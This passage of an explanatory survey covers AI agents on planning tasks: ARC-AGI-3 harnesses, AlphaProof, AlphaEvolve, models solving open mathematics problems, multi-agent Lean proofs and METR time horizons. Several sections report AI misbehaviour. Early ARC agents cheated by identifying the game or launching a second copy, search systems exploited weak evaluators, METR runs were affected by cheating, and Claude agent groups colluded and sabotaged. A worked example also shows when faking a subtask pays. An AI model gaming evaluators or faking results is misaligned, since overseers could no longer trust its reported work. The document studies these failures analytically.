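3. The *simplification* version also receives regular prompts to tidy up its program, for instance by replacing special cases with general rules. The idea is that when many explanations fit a few observations, a simpler one is more likely to hold in new situations.
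4. The *verification* version also has to reproduce the recorded games exactly. It gets a fixed structure for its program and a set of checking tools, which replay every earlier attempt and compare each predicted picture with the recorded one, square by square.

All four versions could write and run code, so even the text version could write a short script when it needed one. The study therefore tests whether an agent benefits from having to maintain a simulator, not whether it benefits from being able to program.

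Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. It started every game with an empty workspace. In early trials, one agent had discovered which game it was playing, and another had apparently started a second copy of the game to use as a simulator. To prevent such cheating in the study, Rodionov removed the games' names, blocked web searches and made it impossible to open a second copy.

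The table shows the average scores:

| Model and effort | Text | Simulator | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The choice of model and effort affected the score most. The average over the four versions rises from 34 in the first row to 73 in the last, while the best and worst versions within each row differ by 5 to 14 points.

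Having to maintain a simulator clearly helped in only one row and hurt in both GPT-5.5 rows. Rodionov suggests that writing the simulator took effort away from solving the game. Simplification usually made up for this, but it made the weakest agent worse, perhaps because the agent was reorganising a program it did not yet understand. The verification version came first every time, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the text version, by a measure based on token prices.

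Its lead over the next best version ranges from 0.6 to 6.8 points, and the smaller leads could easily be chance. In the last row, the verification version scored 4.8 on one game that the text and simplification versions played almost perfectly. One failure of that size lowers a 25-game average by nearly four points. Rodionov calls such failures tunnel vision. In one run that did not count towards the results, an agent with all the checking tools spent 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61.

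Checking a program against past observations cannot prevent this, because the program may reproduce everything the agent has seen and still be wrong about what it has not seen. Aguilar Martín found the same weakness in tests on random games. In a follow-up, Rodionov added a prompt asking a struggling agent what evidence it might have overlooked. The verification version's score with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort rose from 74.8 to 82.0, though the agent also had faster access to the game.

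Rodionov then repeated the comparison between text and verification with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Score | Levels unsolved (of 183) | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra high effort | 92.3 | 5 | – |
| Verification, extra high effort | 99.0 | 0 | 8,347 |
| Text, maximum effort | 96.0 | 0 | 10,111 |
| Verification, maximum effort | 98.8 | 0 | 7,758 |

At maximum effort, the text version solved every level with 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135, and with less than a third of the computation that the verification version needed. So the answer to the question in Rodionov's title is no, at least for this model on these games. A tested simulator still helps the agent use fewer actions, and it let GPT-5.6 Sol finish the set at lower effort.

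GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, so it may have learned something about them in training. Rodionov therefore claims only that it has mastered the public set. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when ARC Prize tested it on semi-private games, which makes it less likely that familiarity alone explains the results.

ARC Prize also reported that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning its actions. ARC Prize's descriptions of the two harnesses do not mention any instruction to do so. If there was none, Astra developed by itself much the same procedure that Schema and Rodionov's agents had to be told to follow, except that it kept the rules in its reasoning instead of in a program.

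This bears on whether planning has to be a separate part of an agent. In the agent of Lehrach and colleagues, the language model writes the world model and a conventional search program does the planning. Rodionov's agents write their own planners. Astra appears to model and plan in one continuous chain of reasoning. However, ARC Prize has published only a description of that reasoning, not an experiment like the one on the Sokoban network, in which researchers changed the plan inside the network and watched its moves change. The written rules may therefore be only part of what determines Astra's choices.

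### The harness or the model

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the new model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Many reports compared its score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. It added that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

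The objection to the comparison is right, but the headline goes too far. With the standard harness, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8 to 62.7. With Astra, changing the harness raised it by 37 points. Preserved reasoning helped the older model much less. With it, that model reached only 38.3 per cent, even on public games that ARC Prize considers easier.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the model for which the effect of the harness is best documented. These are its scores on the 25 public games, all at maximum effort:

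| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3 |
| The same games with preserved reasoning and summaries | 38.3 |
| Rodionov's text version, with files and code | 96.0 |
| Rodionov's verification version | 98.8 |

The largest step is between the second and third rows, when the model gets a workspace where it can keep files and run programs. This step is about twenty times as large as the next one, when the agent has to build and test a simulator. The harnesses also differ in other ways, including their prompts, so the workspace may not account for the whole step. But for this model, having a workspace mattered far more than being required to build and test a simulator.

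Access to a record of past play may matter most. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses a harness that records all past play in a log and retrieves only what the model needs. In the research behind it, such a log achieved scores similar to Schema's with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. Faisal reports that a related idea, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, won first place among the papers in ARC Prize's 2026 competition. Their agent keeps a complete history of what it saw and did, and searches it with code. Unlike a simulator, a history contains no mistaken rules, but the model has to predict for itself what would happen after moves the agent has never tried.

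The competition's main contest required agents to run without internet access on limited hardware, which excluded the leading commercial models. Tufa Labs won it in December with a score of 72.56 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* page lists a $700,000 grand prize for a score of 100 per cent, which no one won.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The agent tests its ideas about a game in short bursts of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files it can consult later. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together. Adding components does not always help, though. One of the three teams that won ARC Prize's first milestone prizes earlier in the year got its best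 result after switching off all the extra components it had built.

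## Searching for proofs and programs with an automatic checker

Mathematics and programming often have a checker that reliably determines whether a proposed proof is correct or how good a proposed program is. This is a better test than an agent has in an unfamiliar game, where it can check its simulator only against what it has already seen. With such a checker, a search can try huge numbers of candidates and discard the bad ones without asking a person. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to search for proofs in this way and AlphaEvolve to search for programs. In 2026, however, language models solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, mostly from a single prompt.

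### AlphaProof: proving a theorem as a game

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero's method to a one-player game, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. A position is a *proof state*, which lists the statements still to prove and the assumptions available for each. A move is a *tactic*, a line of code in the proof language Lean that changes the proof state, for instance by starting a proof by induction. Lean checks each move, and AlphaProof wins when no statements are left to prove.

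Suppose the task is to prove that $n^2 + n$ is even for every natural number $n$. The search might begin like this:

1. The network reads the proof state and suggests two tactics: rewriting $n^2 + n$ as $n(n-1)$, and induction.
2. Lean tries both. It rejects the rewriting, because $n(n-1)$ equals $n^2 - n$. It accepts the induction, which leaves two statements to prove: that $0^2 + 0$ is even, and that $(n+1)^2 + (n+1)$ is even if $n^2 + n$ is.
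3. The network estimates how many more steps the new proof state needs, and the search passes this estimate back up the tree.
4. In later rounds, the search works on the two remaining statements. The harder one follows because $(n+1)^2 + (n+1)$ equals $n^2 + n$ plus $2(n+1)$, and both parts are even.

A chess position has a short list of legal moves, but a tactic can be almost any line of text, so the program considers only the tactics the network suggests. When a tactic splits a statement into parts, the program must prove every part, so that branch is only as promising as its hardest part, much as a chess move is only as good as its result against the best reply.

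AlphaProof needed far more exercises than people had written in Lean. A version of Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, so even a wrong translation could be a useful exercise. The network then learned from the proofs that Lean accepted.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations. For the example, one variant might be that $n^3 + n$ is even. The network learns from the variants it proves and keeps retrying the original problem. Like search during play, this training targets a single problem, but it changes the network's weights instead of growing a tree.

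At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) said the combined result was at silver-medal level. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

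A year later, a language model from OpenAI solved five of the six new problems within the contestants' time limits. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language and used no tools. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation during answering, rather than a method made for the task. A model could now solve problems this hard without a proof checker or a separate tree search.

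### AlphaEvolve: a population of programs

A search can improve a program gradually because one program can be slightly better than another, whereas a proof is either right or wrong. DeepMind's FunSearch, published in January 2024, used a language model to improve programs this way. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes FunSearch as a pioneer in using language models as "mutation operators". Older evolutionary algorithms change programs at random, while a language model's changes have some chance of being sensible. In an eight-dimensional grid with three positions per dimension, FunSearch found 512 points with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496.

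FunSearch rewrote one short function at a time, and AlphaEvolve extended the method to whole programs. A person gives AlphaEvolve instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

A small puzzle can show what happens next. The task is to write as many ones as possible in a 4 × 4 grid without having ones at all four corners of any rectangle. The first program goes through the cells row by row and writes a one wherever this completes no rectangle. It fills the top row and can then add only a single one to each of the others, so it scores 7. One round might go as follows:

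1. The system takes this program from the population and puts it in a prompt that asks for improvements.
2. The language model returns three new versions. One goes through the cells diagonally. Another repeatedly removes a few ones at random and refills the grid in a different order. The third skips the rectangle check in the last row.
3. The evaluator runs all three. The diagonal version scores 8 and the random one scores 9, which is the maximum. The third writes 10 ones but leaves rectangles, so the evaluator rejects it.
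4. The two valid programs join the population, and the next round starts from one of them.

If only the best program survived each round, all the programs could end up using the same idea. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps some variety, for example by evolving several groups separately or by keeping the best program of each length.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies this kind of search to much larger puzzles of the same type. It notes that AlphaEvolve does not train its language model on the target problem, so all discovery happens during the search.

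The evolved program can itself be a search procedure, like the random version in the example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly uses AlphaEvolve in this way because calling a language model takes a lot of compute, while a finished search procedure can try many constructions with little compute.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result, from 2025, also came from evolving a search procedure. The usual method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows with size because a large matrix can be split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and each block can be split again in the same way.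 For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which can be split six times, the method takes about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

Whether 48 is a record depends on which numbers the method has to handle. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a method with 48 multiplications that does not need complex numbers. DeepMind's AlphaTensor had already found a method with 47 in 2022 for arithmetic modulo 2. A method from 1970 needs only 46, but it works only when $xy = yx$. Matrix blocks don't generally satisfy this condition, so the method can't be used repeatedly on larger matrices.

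AlphaTensor was built on AlphaZero and designed for this one kind of problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls it a specialist and AlphaEvolve a generalist, since a user can apply AlphaEvolve to a new problem by writing a new evaluator. It is less clear how much the evolution itself contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues that simpler methods do about as well. One simple method is to ask a language model for many independent programs and keep the best. If that is enough, the model and the evaluator are responsible for most of the success.

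### Open problems from a single prompt

In October 2025, *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* still described language models as unlikely to produce substantial new algorithms by themselves, a view that lasted less than a year.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. TensorFeed reports that it was a general-purpose reasoning model with no search tools made for the problem. The computer scientist Cal Newport, quoted by Marcus in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, thought the main technical news was that the model explored the problem systematically in its chain of thought, without the more intricate software that earlier systems used. The mathematician Thomas Bloom attributed such successes to wide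 technical knowledge and patience with approaches that a person might dismiss as not worth the time.

Around the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten more problems. The model translated its arguments into Lean only after people had used it to write them up, so it may have found them without a formal proof checker. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) took the $2,000 as the cost per problem and noted that OpenAI did not say how much it had spent on problems the model failed to solve.

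On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a far larger release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Only 21 per cent of the results are counterexamples. AlphaEvolve, by comparison, is suited to finding constructions that a program can score, and a proof that something holds in every case has no obvious partial score for it to improve.

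The results took an average of three hours of "ChatGPT Pro" computation each. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. If the unsuccessful attempts took as long as the successful ones, the model used about 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, took far more computation. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or up to 880,000 agent-hours. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), put the cost of the computing power at millions of dollars.

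Some other hard results took more than one prompt. The October release includes a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and OpenAI says it did not come from its standard procedure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the hypothesis itself on 20 November. These cases suggest that using many agents, or having a person direct a model, still helps with the hardest problems. They do not prove that such help was necessary, because nobody has published a comparison in which one agent works on the same problem with the same total computation.

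OpenAI has also disclosed little about what the model does during those three hours. It published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Marcus (2026) objects in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that outsiders cannot tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or improved it repeatedly with Lean's help. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Pro version of GPT-5 used parallel computation while answering, so three hours of Pro computation from a single prompt could include several attempts and a choice among them.

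The October results therefore show that users can solve many open problems without building a search program. The results do not reveal how much hidden search takes place in the model's chain of thought or in the software that runs it.

### What a checker adds

Suppose a model writes a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred. With a perfect checker, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing a correct proof, and 500 have a chance of over 99 per cent. Without a checker, somebody has to read the proofs to find a correct one. A slightly unreliable checker is much less useful than a perfect one. If it accepts every correct proof but also 2 per cent of the wrong ones, then in 100 attempts it accepts, on average, one correct proof and about two wrong ones. Making more attempts doesn't change this proportion, so only about a third of the accepted proofs are correct.

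A checker can also help during training by rewarding correct work without human graders, as Lean did for AlphaProof. A model trained this way may later need the checker less. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the October results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The published proofs were thus mostly sound, although OpenAI may have filtered out many bad ones first.

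For many tasks, nobody can write a checker. No program can reliably decide whether a business strategy is wise or a historical argument is convincing. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). One explanation is that training and search are both harder without a checker. Slow feedback may be another. A company might need years to find out whether its strategy worked, and even then it would not know how the alternatives would have turned out.

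### When search exploits the evaluator

Suppose the evaluator in the grid puzzle compared only neighbouring rows. A program could then fill every cell in the first and third rows and one cell in each of the other two. Neighbouring rows would have only one filled column in common, so the evaluator would find no rectangles and give a score of 10, although the true maximum is 9. Evolution would favour this program over every program that obeys the puzzle's rule. Robot planners exploit errors in a learned world model in a similar way.

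*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that checked a condition, such as a function never being negative, only at a sample of points. A function could then pass the check while being negative between those points.

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that evolved faster code for graphics processors, but some of the speed-ups were false. The evaluator left the correct answers in memory, and some programs passed the test by reusing them instead of doing the calculation. Sakana AI acknowledged the error and made its evaluator stricter.

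*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many by exploiting a badly specified goal. In one video game, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations that made it appear successful. Dharna and colleagues argue that more capable models can make such failures worse, but that the same tendency can lead to real discoveries if researchers define the goal well and check the results rigorously.

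Agents that can run their own experiments have more ways to cheat, because they may be able to find and read the evaluator's files. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which uses such agents to evolve programs, therefore includes audits of evaluation access along with its results.

Lean is much harder to exploit, but it checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. People still have to compare the formal statement with the original question, though this is usually far less work than checking the proof. OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis has a 199-page paper and a nine-line formal statement.

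## Agents on work that takes days

A checker can decide whether one proof or program works, but a large project needs thousands of them to fit together, and the person in charge may state the goal in a single sentence. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini asked 16 agents to write from scratch a compiler that could translate the Linux kernel's source code into machine code. Using nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of model calls, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor.

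### Plans kept in files

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context*, and a project that lasts days produces far more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness. On a long project, the agent typically splits the goal into subtasks, writes them in a file, works on one and tests the result. If the test fails, it repairs the work or changes the plan. When the context is nearly full, it writes a summary and continues from there. A lead agent can also assign the subtasks to other agents. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, one agent plans an investigation and then creates others to search at the same time.

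Splitting tasks is an old idea in AI. A *hierarchical task network* planner starts from a task, such as "deliver the red parcel", and a set of *methods*, which describe how to divide tasks into subtasks. One method might divide the delivery into fetching the parcel, driving to the shop and unloading. Another might divide the fetching into driving to the parcel and loading it. The planner applies methods until only basic actions remain, and tries a different method when it reaches a dead end. People write the methods in advance, so the planner cannot handle a task that nobody foresaw. A language model can make up methods as it goes, but nothing guarantees that completing its subtasks will complete the original task.

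Replanning dates back to at least the early 1970s. The Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey, which used the STRIPS planner, monitored whether the rest of its plan could still work by comparing the situation with a list of preconditions, and made a new plan if necessary. A software project has no such list, so agents working on one rely on tests.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n$ above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. Mathematicians at Imperial College London have been rewriting a proof in Lean since 2024, with funding until 2029. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents, working under the researcher Tianyi Peng, wrote about six billion tokens.

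Mathematicians supplied the top level of the plan. The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument and took the opening steps from the Imperial project. The agents divided this route into about 30,000 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Peng occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, soon.

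In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The human team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had helped to build.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides work through *proof-sketches*. A proof-sketch proves a theorem by assuming other statements, which may not have been proved yet. Suppose one agent submits a sketch of theorem A that assumes B and C, and Lean confirms that A follows from them. Two other agents can then work on B and C at the same time without looking at A, or split them further. Once both have proofs, the platform marks A as proved.

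A proof-sketch works like a method in a hierarchical task network, except that Lean checks that completing the subtasks would prove the theorem. Lean cannot check in advance that the subtasks can be completed, since a statement to be proved may be false. In another Prove2Me project, an agent based a sketch on a false theorem, which a second agent disproved. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected version completed that branch of the proof.

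Merging the work was easy because every statement and every proof had its own file, so two agents never edited the same text. But this also led to duplication in the proof, which has 13 million lines. By Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

The agents' estimates of how long steps would take were poor in both directions:

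- On day 4, one agent noticed that a lemma rated at "days" depended on a theorem by Ribet that the project had rated at months.
- On the morning of day 5, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem. The agents finished it that evening.
- On day 10, a step rated at "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

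Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it. A false lemma still passed one review on the last day, but another agent caught it by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. Such mistakes wasted time but could not get into the finished proof, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement.

Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it relies on, so the team checked the proofs again over the next two days. They recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project. Two independent checking programs also accepted the result.

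### Why small errors need not add up

A common argument against long projects is that errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any error is fatal, its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

and its chance of completing 1,000 steps is about 1 in 23,000. The calculation assumes that nobody ever notices an error. Suppose a test catches 95 per cent of errors and the agent repeats a step until the result passes. About 1 step in 2,000 then contains a hidden error, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to 95 per cent.

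But that test would be far too weak for a project with 30,000 steps. It would leave about 15 hidden errors on average, and the chance of leaving none would be less than one in a million. The Fermat project therefore depended on a checker as reliable as Lean. Software tests miss more errors than Lean does, although a hidden error in a compiler may affect only a few programs instead of making the whole compiler useless.

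Small gains in reliability also matter more than they seem to. Without checking, an agent with a 1 per cent error rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

### Measuring the length of a task

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run by itself. The 11 days of the Fermat project are therefore not a time horizon.

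METR gives a model many tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ the model's horizon, the estimated chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, for example, a model has a 35 per cent chance on a 24-hour task and an 80 per cent chance on one of about 2.4 hours. So a 12-hour horizon does not mean that somebody can hand over 12 hours of work and rely on the result. METR (2026) also warns that the 80 per cent figure is not an independent measurement. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80 per cent horizon can fall.

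In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks. It had just enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

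Cheating made the measurements even less certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR produced three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the affected runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of them robust.

Critics have also questioned the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *How to game the METR plot* objects that many of the longer tasks come from cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies train for, so the results may not apply to other work.

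The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3, but changed their doubling time by less than 10 per cent. Cotra estimates that the horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

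In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that models' judgment still lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A long time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan a project whose success is a matter of judgment.

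### Shared goals and local incentives

Agents on a team usually share an overall goal, but they still face a coordination game like the two trucks at the bridge. If two agents choose the same lemma, one of them wastes its work. A shared list of claimed tasks solves this, just as a signal that both drivers can see does for the trucks. It also saves communication, since 1,000 agents can check one list instead of coordinating across 499,500 pairs.

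Agents that share results can achieve much more than the same number working separately. Suppose a task requires two discoveries, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of making each one. If ten agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes both is under 10 per cent. If they share discoveries, the chance that the team makes both is 42 per cent. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found that a communicating team solved as many ARC-AGI-3 tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size. In another test, four agents compressed a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution. But independent agents sometimes did better when computing power was limited or progress was hard to measure.

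Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large swarms of agents will increase capabilities dramatically. One limit is work that must be done in sequence. If a tenth of a project is sequential, even 1,000 agents can finish the project at most ten times as fast as one agent.

Incentives can also diverge from the common goal. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for closing a subtask, minus 0.4 for effort if it does the work honestly or 0.1 if it fakes the result. If reviewers catch a fake with probability $q$, faking yields $0.9 - q$ on average and honest work yields 0.6, so the agent does better by faking whenever $q$ is below 0.3. Prove2Me tries to align the incentives by giving contributors credit when later proofs use their statements.

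Cheating could also spread from one agent to another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents are susceptible to reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended work. It warns that quirks harmless in one agent might compound into bad outcomes for a group.

An agent that weighed risks and benefits would cheat more after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, because it would lower its estimate of $q$, and less after seeing one fail. An agent that imitated its teammates, however, might cheat more after seeing either. In that case, better reviewing would keep bad work out of the result but wouldn't stop cheating from spreading, so a team might also have to remove failed cheats from its shared records.

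A clear hierarchy may avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they use one another like tools, with defined inputs and outputs. They have more difficulty as long-lived peers with their own goals, and experiments with groups of Claude agents produced collusion, sabotage and coordination failures.

### Explicit planning or stronger models

In the August project, the agents failed until they had Prove2Me's graph of open tasks, which is evidence that explicit structure matters. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes a rerun without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers used a database, the version-control program Git and Lean's ordinary tools. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long.

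The newer model and the larger team evidently made the special platform unnecessary. But the agents started with 60 statements to prove, rather than just the one-line goal. These included 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, and the agents also received the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The list of statements was already a plan, and finding good milestones may be one of the hardest parts of the job.

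Other comparisons have similar problems. In an earlier project, 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 formalised a textbook in 130,000 lines. On Prove2Me, six agents with newer models wrote 151,000 lines for a different textbook. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better models and a better harness could each explain the drop in the number of agents, and that separating the two effects would require varying the harness while keeping the model fixed.

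METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's final result after about 4.4 hours. This was a pilot with a single task, and participants did some of the planning, but it shows a sizeable gain from changing only the model.

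The evidence suggests that stronger models are the main cause of recent gains, as it did for ARC-AGI-3. These models now do planning that used to require a specialised platform or a person. They still needed a shared record of the work and a reliable checker, and nobody has reported a run in which the newer model had to find its own milestones.
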